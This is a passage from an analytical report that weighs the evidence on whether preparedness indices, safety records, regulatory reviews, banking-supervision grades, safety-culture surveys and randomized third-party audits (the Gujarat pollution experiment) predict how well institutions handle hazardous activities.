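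Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons. Health workers already have tests and often treatments or vaccines for diseases such as measles, but in early 2020 they had little to use against COVID-19. The JEE also mainly measures whether policies, procedures and systems exist, not how good they are or how fast a country could expand them. A laboratory that can test for a known disease may satisfy an assessor even if it could not test a whole city. In April 2020 the United States had carried out nearly 4 million tests, while Nigeria, with almost two-thirds as many people, had carried out about 7,000.

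A score that predicts outcomes in small, frequent outbreaks may therefore fail in the rare, large ones that matter most to a competence condition. But the contrast may be partly due to how deaths were counted. The figures for ordinary diseases were estimates of all deaths, while those for COVID-19 included only the deaths that governments had recorded.

### Missing deaths and older populations

Countries with good laboratories and complete death records report a larger share of their COVID-19 deaths, and they also tend to score higher on preparedness. Comparing scores with reported deaths can therefore make good preparation look harmful. Well-prepared countries also tend to be rich and to have older populations, in which the same virus kills more people.

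Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems. For 183 countries they took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute. This captures deaths that nobody diagnosed as COVID-19. They then worked out how many people would have died if each age group in the country had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

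comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates for each age group

Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 20,000 excess deaths, but one has 2 million people over 65 and the other has only 500,000. If the reference rate is 50 deaths per 100,000 for younger people and 1,500 per 100,000 for older people, the expected number of deaths is 34,000 in the older country and 12,250 in the younger one. The ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.59 in the older country and 1.63 in the younger one, so the older country did much better after adjusting for age, although the same share of its people died.

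Before the age adjustment, the GHS Index had a correlation of +0.11 with excess death rates, which could easily be chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for income, a score five points higher was associated with an age-adjusted mortality ratio 0.21 lower (the world average was 1.79). They mainly used the index's 2021 edition, which is a weakness in a test of prediction, but the 2019 scores gave nearly identical results.

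A later paper with the same lead author, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024), separates the effects of correcting for missing deaths and for age. At 100 days after a country's first case, a 10 percent higher score on the index was associated with about 3 percent more reported deaths. After correcting for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths. After correcting for age as well, it was associated with 16 percent fewer, the only one of the three figures that was clearly different from zero.

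These corrections are reasonable and make it hard to argue that preparation was useless or harmful. But a correlation of −0.39 is modest. If the scores and ratios both followed a bell curve, about 63 percent of countries with above-average scores would have below-average mortality, compared with 50 percent by chance. The announcement on the project's own website, GHS Index, made a much stronger claim, that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower mortality than less prepared nations. Three of the study's authors worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

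### Islands and income

Many small islands scored low on the GHS Index but had few deaths because they could close their borders. Boyd, Baker and Wilson therefore analysed 47 island and 142 non-island jurisdictions separately in *The Global Health Security Index*. They used scores from 2019, before the pandemic could influence them, and age-adjusted excess deaths for 2020 and 2021.

Among non-island countries, higher scores predicted fewer excess deaths, even after the researchers controlled for income and corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher was associated with about 27 fewer. Among island countries, scores had no meaningful relationship with excess deaths, which averaged 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere.

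This is probably the best evidence for the index. Separating islands from other countries makes sense, since a border closure can work without a good laboratory. However, it was already well known by then that islands had done well, and deciding which countries counted as islands required judgment. Boyd and colleagues counted the United Kingdom as an island, although it has a land border with Ireland and a rail tunnel to France.

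*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) went back to reported deaths and found something similar to the early studies. It compared JEE scores from 96 countries with figures reported by July 2021, adjusting for age and urbanisation. Higher scores were associated with more reported infections but had no clear relationship with deaths. They were also associated with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia, which agrees with what Jain and colleagues found for ordinary diseases. The COVID-19 figures need caution because the summary statistics give an average of 276,323 deaths per million people, more than a quarter of the population. Some of the labels have probably been swapped. The study also doesn't correct for missing deaths, so it cannot show that the later, favourable results were wrong.

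Income is a more serious challenge to those results. Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in a letter titled *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income*. Adding income to the model may not be enough, because an extra $1,000 per person matters far more in a poor country than in a rich one. A model that treats every $1,000 alike can miss part of income's effect, which may then be mistaken for an effect of the index. Boyd and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for income, which deals with much of this problem.

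*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Across all 59, higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years.

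For example, suppose every advanced economy scores around 58 and has 5 percent more deaths than usual, while every emerging economy scores around 47 and has 15 percent more. The index would then predict deaths across the whole sample, but it wouldn't help predict which of two rich countries would have fewer excess deaths. The real pattern may be less stark, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest relationship within each group hard to detect. The sample also contains few poor countries. Still, Jang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a high score indicates much about a country beyond its general level of development.

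### How the choice of outcome can rescue or sink an index

Ledesma and colleagues repeated their calculation with estimates of excess deaths from WHO and from *The Economist*, and the relationship vanished:

| Source of excess deaths | Adjusted for | Result for the GHS Index |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | Nothing | Correlation of +0.11, possibly chance |
| IHME | Age | Correlation of −0.39 |
| IHME | Age and income | Ratio 0.21 lower for every five points |
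| WHO | Age and income | Ratio 0.07 higher for every five points, possibly chance |
| *The Economist* | Age and income | Ratio 0.01 higher for every five points, possibly chance |

Their explanation is that the WHO and *Economist* models rely more heavily on reported deaths, which well-prepared countries count more completely. That may be right, but many countries lack complete death records, so researchers must estimate the missing deaths with a model. If the model assumes that countries with weak institutions miss more deaths, that assumption will partly create the relationship researchers later find in the results. Using only countries with good records avoids this problem but leaves out most poor countries.

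A researcher who could choose among three estimates of deaths and three end dates, and could decide separately whether to include income and whether to include islands, would have 36 possible analyses. If the index had no predictive value and each analysis had a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly favouring it, 36 independent analyses would have a 60 percent chance of producing at least one favourable result. The real chance is lower because the analyses overlap heavily, but it is still well above 2.5 percent. An opponent of the index could search the same analyses for a result against it.

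A blog post about the island research, *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), advises researchers to ask what might be wrong with their data when a result contradicts well-founded expectations. This is good advice, and following it exposed real errors in the early studies. But researchers who check only the surprising results will leave mistakes that favour the index in place, even if they are honest. A government that planned to rely on a score could reduce this bias by publishing, before any disaster, which outcome it would use to judge the score, over what period and with which adjustments.

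### Having capacity and using it

The United States had the highest preparedness score in the world, but its age-adjusted excess deaths were only the 41st lowest among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues studied. They attribute this to a fragmented response. States adopted different control measures, official rules delayed the early use of diagnostic tests, and mixed messages from officials may have made people less willing to follow the rules. The country had laboratories and specialists, but these do little until leaders decide to use them. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the medical journal BMJ, also blames failures of political leadership and the dismissal of scientific evidence in many countries.

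The GHS Index did contain a warning, since the United States ranked only 30th among the same 57 countries in the risk environment category, but its high scores in other categories outweighed this in the total. WHO does not average scores this way when it grades vaccine regulators.

Risk environment was also the category most closely related to mortality, with a correlation of −0.59. One of its components, a general rating of government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.03 for the emergency response operations score. Risk environment was the only category that still predicted fewer deaths when they were measured using the WHO and *Economist* estimates. The least specialised part of the index worked best, which is a problem for a specialised index, especially since general governance ratings largely follow wealth.

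Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues argue in *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* that economic inequality has predicted how well countries did and preparedness measures have not. They note that Vietnam, Ethiopia and Norway ranked below the United States but fared better. Norway is a fair comparison, but Ethiopia has a young population and may have left many deaths uncounted, the same problems that distorted the early studies.

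According to Goldschmidt, a score can predict how a country will do only if it measures the country's capabilities and also forecasts what the government will choose to do with them. He calls this "a seemingly quixotic quest" and thinks better data would not remove the difficulty. An election can change a country's leaders while its laboratories and written plans stay the same.

### Should a preparedness score have to predict anything?

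After the first year of COVID-19, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review body, called for a fundamental reassessment of the scores. It wanted measures of "operational capacities in real-world stress situations", including the points where coordination and decision-making may fail.

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the existing measures. They argue that total deaths are a poor summary of a country's success, since a government might do well before vaccines arrive and badly afterwards, or protect some groups and not others. The total also leaves out the social and economic damage that governments were trying to limit. More fundamentally, they say nobody designed these scores to predict outcomes. The JEE exists to find gaps that a government or a donor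 can fill, such as a missing laboratory. By contrast, other countries cannot hold a government to account for lacking good leaders or public trust. On this view, the capacities in the scores are necessary for a good response but not sufficient.

This is a good defence of the JEE as a tool for improvement. A health ministry that learns it has too few epidemiologists can hire more, whether or not the total score predicts anything. But the claim that the capacities are necessary is doubtful, because many islands kept deaths low without them. It may hold for countries that can't keep a virus out.

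The defence also involves a concession about prediction, which matters most for a competence condition. A regulator deciding whether to permit a hazardous activity has to judge how the institution will perform, so it needs indicators that predict performance. It cannot make anyone provide good leadership, but it can refuse permission where leadership is bad, an option that other countries lack when they encourage a government to prepare. The panel's proposal suits the regulator's purpose better because it would assess what officials do under pressure. But exercises and other measures of performance under stress would also have to be tested for prediction, and they may not predict better just because they look more realistic.

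### What a licensing decision could have rested on

Suppose that in late 2019 an international body had to decide which countries could host a laboratory working with dangerous viruses, and wanted to be sure that each host could control an outbreak. The scores would have helped it find specific weaknesses. If a country could not trace contacts or test for common diseases, the body could have asked it to fix the problem before hosting the laboratory. A good JEE score would also have been some evidence that a country could handle a small outbreak of a familiar disease.

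If the stakes required 95 percent confidence in the host, as in the earlier example, neither score could have justified a licence by itself. On the favourable estimate from Ledesma and colleagues, a country with an above-average score had only about a 63 percent chance of doing better than average, which is a low standard when most countries did badly. Raising the pass mark would not have solved the problem, since the strictest possible rule would have admitted only the United States. Requiring good scores on both measures would probably have added little, because they agree so closely.

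Automatically refusing countries with low scores would have been a different mistake, because it would have turned away islands that went on to keep COVID-19 out. The body could have allowed for this by asking each low-scoring country how it planned to control an outbreak, and then checking whether it could close its borders in practice.

National COVID-19 death tolls show how a country copes with a virus that is already spreading. A decision to license a laboratory also depends on whether staff can keep a virus inside the building, so even a score that predicted COVID-19 deaths perfectly would have informed only part of that decision. The GHS Index includes scores for biosafety and biosecurity, but COVID-19 deaths are a poor test of them. To judge whether the laboratory could contain a virus, the licensing body would have needed evidence about the laboratory and its inspectors.

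## What safety records and regulatory reviews reveal

Unlike preparedness scores, safety records come from real operation, but when disasters are rare, nearly every institution has a good one.

### What an accident-free record can prove

Suppose a reactor has the same small chance, p, of a severe accident every year. The probability that it runs for n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This probability falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so the highest yearly rate reasonably compatible with a clean record (the 95 percent upper bound) is about 3/n. Forty clean years at one reactor therefore rule out only rates above 7.5 percent a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 clean reactor-years.

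Commercial nuclear reactors worldwide have accumulated only about 20,000 reactor-years of operation. Counting just Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima gives three severe accidents, or one per 6,700 reactor-years, with an upper bound on the rate of about one per 2,600. Counting the five damaged reactors instead gives one per 4,000. Neither count is obviously right, because the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause and the formula for the upper bound assumes independent accidents.

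The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, but reactors get older, companies change owners, and experienced staff retire. In 2001, for example, the American nuclear industry had evidence that certain metal tubes were more likely to crack in reactors that had run longer and hotter. A clean record from a reactor's first 20 years would not rule out a fault that takes 25 years to develop.

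An accident is much stronger evidence about an operator's competence than the lack of one. Suppose half of all operators are competent, with an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the rest have a rate of 1 in 500. After ten years without an accident, the probability that an operator is competent rises only from 0.50 to 0.505. If the operator has an accident in that time, the probability falls to about 0.05. A regulator can reasonably hold a severe accident against an applicant, but should give it almost no credit for avoiding one.

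### Davis-Besse's good ratings

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose crew found the stuck valve in 1977, later came close to a severe accident. In March 2002, its owner, FirstEnergy, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the six-inch-thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water. It was less than a quarter of an inch thick and had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

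*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined why the NRC had missed the damage at Davis-Besse. The NRC rated plants on its own inspection findings and on indicators that the companies reported, such as equipment failures and coolant leakage. Davis-Besse had received only green ratings, the best possible, under the system the NRC introduced in April 2000. The NRC had also considered the owner a good performer before then, although the corrosion had been under way for at least four years.

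The leakage figures show how a plant can deteriorate and keep its green rating. Until 1998, unexplained leaks were about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. In 1999 FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve that had been leaking much more, but the rate then settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute. That was up to four times the old level but far below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so the NRC did not pursue it.

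The warnings inside the building were more obvious. Staff seldom had to clean the air coolers before 1998, but then had to clear acid deposits from them 28 times in less than three years. Deposits clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times. NRC inspectors knew about the acid and about rust in the monitors' filters, but did not realise that these could be signs that the reactor vessel was corroding. They also assumed that FirstEnergy would fix whatever was wrong.

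Davis-Besse's good rating made the problem harder to find. Plants with good ratings got fewer inspections and less discussion at regional meetings, and inspectors left minor issues out of their reports after 2000. The NRC also had no senior project engineer for the plant for much of the period. Davis-Besse may therefore have lacked bad findings only because few people were looking.

NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the GAO report did not give a balanced picture of the agency's actions. It argued that the agency has to rely heavily on companies for complete and accurate information. This is a fair point, since a plant produces several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, and it is easier to pick out the important ones afterwards. However, people could have noticed at the time that a rare cleaning job had become routine.

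GAO also found that the rating system did not directly assess safety culture. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, FirstEnergy had put off a change that would have made the lid easier to inspect. According to NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the agency later strengthened its ability to detect weaknesses in safety culture during inspections.

### Japan's review before Fukushima

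In June 2007, ten senior regulators from nine countries and a group of IAEA staff spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). They compared its laws, organisation and procedures with IAEA standards, interviewed officials and watched one inspection. The IAEA's report on the review, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), describes this kind of review as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and warns against judging a regulator by the number of recommendations it receives.

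The reviewers concluded that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework for nuclear safety. According to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, they also commended the government for updating it after earlier incidents. But they found some weaknesses. For example, the division of work between NISA and a separate safety commission was unclear, and NISA paid too little attention to human and organisational causes of accidents.

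The reviewers' most important mistake was about the independence of NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the law required the minister to put safety first. The reviewers judged NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that the law make this clearer. After Fukushima, the parliamentary commission found that the regulators had in practice let the industry regulate itself.

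How officials had treated TEPCO, a powerful company, was better evidence about their independence than the ministry's organisation chart. In 2000 an engineer reported that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. Officials took about two years to make the case public, and they revealed the engineer's name to TEPCO. This was public knowledge well before the review, so the reviewers could have used it.

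The team had visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant on Japan's west coast. Sixteen days after the mission ended, an earthquake shook the plant harder than its designers had allowed for. This further warning gave NISA a reason to doubt the industry's other assumptions about natural hazards, though it did not reveal the tsunami danger at Fukushima.

A correct criticism helps only if somebody acts on it. Japan did not invite the usual follow-up mission before the accident. When another IAEA team came in 2016, it again found that inspections needed strengthening. *IAEA* (2016), a news report carried by Phys.org, quotes a Japanese regulator, Masakazu Shima, as saying that the 2007 mission had raised the problem but Japan had never acted on it. Any government that relies on such a review should therefore check what happened to the previous review's recommendations.

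### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, which rates other countries' aviation regulators, had an excellent safety record of its own. No major American passenger airline had a fatal accident between February 2009 and April 2018. Then two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor.

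The American record mostly reflected how well airlines flew and maintained aircraft with long histories, so it was poor evidence of how well the FAA could assess a new design. The FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. An international panel concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough to assess it independently.

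Even a competent regulator has to delegate, because none could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But it also has to supervise the people it relies on, and there were public reasons to doubt that the FAA could. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA lacked an effective way to decide how many staff this supervision needed or to direct them to the greatest risks. That same year, Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA cases and promised to improve its compliance. The FAA fined it again in 2021 for breaking that promise.

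After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and issued instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

The flight record could not have shown in time whether the MAX was as safe as earlier 737s. The MAX had made only about half a million flights by then. Even with no crashes, that would have shown only that its accident rate was below six per million flights. Earlier 737s had about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, and showing with 95 percent confidence that the MAX matched that rate would take 15 million flights without a fatal accident. When a design is new, a regulator has to rely on the quality of the checking, so it matters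 a great deal who does the checking.

### Compliance with banking principles

These three cases show that an institution can have good ratings and serious faults, but not how often this happens. Many plants have leaks that turn out to be harmless, and few people write reports about them. Banking offers a better sample because assessors have graded bank supervisors in many countries on the Basel Core Principles, the international standards for overseeing banks.

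Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2010), in *Basel Core Principles and Bank Risk*, compared these grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured soundness by the Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its returns would have to fall to wipe out its equity. A bank with a 1 percent return, equity worth 10 percent of its assets and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point has a Z-score of 11. Neither overall compliance nor any individual part of it was reliably related to banks' Z-scores. Compliance also did not predict the soundness of whole banking systems.

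Later studies are more favourable. Bitar, Ben Naceur and colleagues (2017), in *Basel Compliance and Financial Stability*, found that compliance had a strong positive effect on Z-scores. Dordevic, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening Bank Regulation and Supervision*, analysed 8,590 banks in 26 countries, using grades from 2013 to 2017. They concentrated on three of the 29 principles and estimated how soundness differed when a country scored one grade higher on a four-grade scale:

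| Principle | Z-score multiplied by, most banks | Z-score multiplied by, largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor has a clear mandate and powers | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Supervisor is independent and has enough resources | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Supervisor sets and enforces standards for how banks are run | 0.9, possibly chance | 2.0 |

The first two results are large for most banks. However, 69 percent of the 8,590 banks were American and shared one set of grades, so the study has far less independent evidence than the number of banks suggests. Dordevic and colleagues got similar overall results without the American banks, but that left only 25 countries. They also caution that the relationship may not be causal.

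The results for the largest banks, those with assets worth at least a tenth of their country's economy, matter most for preventing a crisis. For these banks, the apparent benefit of a strong and independent supervisor was so small that it could easily be due to chance. The sample included only about 25 of them, too few to conclude that supervision makes no difference. Still, a country could not use these results to show that its supervisor can control its most dangerous banks.

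The Z-score also has a weakness, because it uses recent returns. A bank that takes a hidden risk can report steady profits until the risk materialises, and its Z-score will make it look very safe. The studies therefore test whether one indicator predicts another, and only partly whether supervision prevents failures.

### Safety culture in American reactors

After the Fukushima accident, the National Research Council concluded that weak safety culture had contributed to it. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, instead measured safety culture before looking at performance. In the summer of 2010, they surveyed random samples of staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of the total, and got 2,876 usable responses. Staff rated their agreement with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production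 goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

Sites with better safety cultures generally had fewer problems. The statistically significant correlations with the overall safety culture score ranged from about −0.26 to −0.45. For unplanned reactor shutdowns, the correlation was −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 in the next. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.27 means about 59 percent of sites with above-average scores would have fewer shutdowns than average the following year. With only 63 sites, the true next-year correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.49.

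Only three of the 11 measures were significantly related to the overall score in both years. The more detailed results also varied from year to year. For example, the correlation between staff opinions of their training and unplanned shutdowns was −0.46 in 2010, one of the strongest in the study, but −0.09 in 2011. A regulator that based a rule on the 2010 training scores would have found little support for it in the 2011 data.

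These results are more encouraging than those for most indicators of competence, because the survey came before the 2011 outcomes and covered nearly the whole industry. But unplanned shutdowns are not severe accidents, and the study could not show that culture caused the difference. It also found no score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones, which a licensing rule would need. The researchers worked for the NRC and for the industry's own safety body. The staff who responded had no reason to think that a licence depended on their answers. If a licence did depend on them, managers could easily tell staff what to write.

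Some questions would be useless even without such pressure. Nearly everyone strongly agreed that they were personally responsible for safety, so their answers did little to distinguish good sites from bad ones. The workplace injury rate was the only performance measure with no significant link to the overall score in either year. A company may be good at preventing falls and burns and still run a dangerous plant. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, visiting executives were on board to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury.

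### More reports can mean more danger or more candour

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so they should give a regulator more to work with. But it only learns about the ones that people report:

reports = near misses × share reported

Suppose one plant has 200 near misses a year and staff report 20 percent of them, while another has 80 and staff report 75 percent. The first plant files 40 reports and the second files 60, although the second is much safer. A rule that penalised plants for the number of reports would penalise the safer plant more and encourage its staff to report less. AI companies' incident disclosures are ambiguous in the same way, because a high count can reflect either more incidents or fuller reporting.

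Even small inconveniences can discourage reporting. At Davis-Besse, the person who found a fault often had to fix it too, and GAO found that staff did not always enter problems into the plant's official system. To make reporting easier in aviation, NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects confidential reports, and the FAA waives some penalties for people who use the system.

Safety reports are also easier to interpret if we know who received them. American nuclear workers can take a safety concern directly to the NRC, and in 2010 sites had between one and 66 of these allegations each. Morrow and colleagues found more allegations at sites where staff thought their coworkers were less likely to question and report unsafe conditions. They suggest that workers may go to the NRC when they lose confidence in their company's process. Many internal reports and few outside complaints would therefore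 be a better sign than the reverse, if staff feel free to complain.

An assessor can check whether staff report problems candidly by comparing their reports with events that nobody can easily hide, such as automatic shutdowns recorded by reactors and sudden drops in altitude recorded by aircraft. If staff reported nearly all of these events before anyone asked, their other reports probably deserve some trust.

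### Records that are worth asking for

Repeated small failures are more informative than a clean accident record because they happen often enough to count. Suppose a fault that staff thought they had fixed comes back on average once a year at a competent plant and three times a year at a weak one. If half of all plants are competent, a plant with three such repeats in three years is about 94 percent likely to be competent, while a plant with eight is about 6 percent likely to be. An assessor can therefore learn far more from three years of these counts than from ten years without a disaster.

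Judging a plant by its recurring faults depends on an honest count and on knowing how often faults recur at good plants. The assessor should compare a plant with its own past as well as with the legal limit. At Davis-Besse, the change in the leak rate was a warning even though the rate was legal.

The time an institution takes to fix known faults also shows how its managers respond to problems they know about. An assessor could ask when each serious fault was first reported, when it was repaired, and why any repair was delayed. Davis-Besse's postponed modification and Japan's inspection problem would have stood out on such a list. Long delays need an explanation, but they may not indicate incompetence, since some faults are harder to fix than others.

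The records also need checking. At Davis-Besse, the reactor lid was recorded as cleaned in 2000, although workers had left much of the acid in place. Managers who know a regulator will judge them on repair times have a reason to close cases early. Inspectors could deal with this by visiting a random sample of repairs marked as complete.

The most revealing part of a regulator's record is how it acts when safety would cost a powerful company a lot of money. Dordevic and colleagues report that more than a fifth of the assessments of banking supervisors described a lack of assertiveness or willingness to act. Some supervisors imposed only small fines, and others did nothing about repeated violations.

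Penalty counts are ambiguous in the same way as counts of near-miss reports. By 2004 the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. That could mean that plants were well run, that companies gave way before the NRC had to issue an order, or that the agency was reluctant to use its power.

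An assessor could ask for every recent case in which a regulator's staff proposed a costly action against a large company, and check what happened next. In the autumn of 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order that would have shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant by December so that FirstEnergy could check for cracked tubes. The company wanted to wait until the end of March, and the NRC agreed to mid-February. The agency's risk estimate was above the level it generally accepted, and it did not explain the decision for more than a year.

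## Evidence that is harder to fake

An assessor can look for more decisions like the NRC's on whether to shut down Davis-Besse, or create similar tests by asking institutions to do something that is much harder for a badly run institution than for a well-run one.

### When an act separates good institutions from bad

A costly signal is an act that a competent institution can afford more easily than an incompetent one, so that it tells them apart. Suppose a regulator will license a plant only if the owner lets inspectors in at any hour for a year and repairs every serious fault within 30 days. A well-run plant has few faults, so this costs its owner $4 million. At a badly run plant it costs $15 million. Who applies depends on what the licence is worth:

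| Value of the licence | Competent owner's gain | Incompetent owner's gain | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | −$1 million | −$12 million | Nobody |
| $10 million | $6 million | −$5 million | Only the competent owner |
| $20 million | $16 million | $5 million | Both |

The signal works only if the reward is greater than the cost to the competent owner and less than the cost to the incompetent one. A flat $12 million fee could not distinguish them, because either both would pay it or neither would.

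The last row is a problem for very valuable technologies. If a licence is worth billions, an incompetent company can afford almost any inspection, so the regulator has to demand more as the licence becomes more valuable. But an incompetent company that repaired every fault would at least end up better run, unlike one that only paid a fee.

A test can also be a costly signal if failing it is expensive. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million and companies that fail the test lose a $10 million deposit. If competent companies pass 90 percent of the time and incompetent ones 20 percent, a competent company gains $8 million on average by applying and an incompetent one loses $6 million. If incompetent companies learn to game the test and pass 60 percent of the time, they gain $2 million on average. The deposit would then have to exceed $15 million to deter them.

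All of this assumes that institutions know how competent they are. An overconfident company will put down the deposit in good faith, so the regulator still needs a test that can identify such a company.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

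Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
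- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, that system's auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the surprise checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors had put most of their readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

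| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, surprise checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over surprise checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not from recruiting more honest auditors.

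About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent reduction. The size of the effect is uncertain. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it by a third to almost a half, although Duflo and colleagues thought these readings were genuine.

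Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. In over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities, compared with less than 10 percent for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

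The experiment tested all four parts together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. Without surprise checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Without random assignment, they would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again.

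### Applying the result to states and large companies

Under the old system in Gujarat, firms hired their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market without this conflict of interest. But Gujarat's system was so bad that almost any independent check would have improved it, so the same reform would probably achieve less where assessors are already fairly honest.

Pollution is also easier to check than competence. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, but two honest teams could disagree about whether a nuclear regulator is independent. Surprise checks work better for the parts of an assessment with clear answers, such as whether an inspector visited a site on the recorded date.

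The plants in the experiment had little power over the regulator. Each had reported investment of less than 100 million rupees (about $2 million), and the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Nobody can cut off a state's utilities, and a large company might lobby whoever runs the central fund.

Another difficulty is finding enough assessors. Dozens of audit firms worked in the experiment, but far fewer people are qualified to review a reactor regulator or a frontier AI developer, and many of them know each other. For complex institutions, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year, since each new one has to learn how the client works, but this would also give auditor and client more time to become friendly. The researchers warn that even the surprise checkers might start colluding with auditors in the long run.

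A government can impose random assignment and central payment of auditors on companies, as Gujarat did after the experiment. According to J-PAL, software has assigned Gujarat's environmental auditors at random since 2015. Countries would have to agree to such a system among themselves, and the powerful ones might insist on a say in who assesses them.

### Graded drills at American reactors

Every two years, staff at each American nuclear plant must respond to a simulated emergency while inspectors watch. They have to recognise how serious the emergency is, notify the authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it, estimate the radiation dose and recommend how to protect the public. The NRC evaluates the company, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates state and local authorities.

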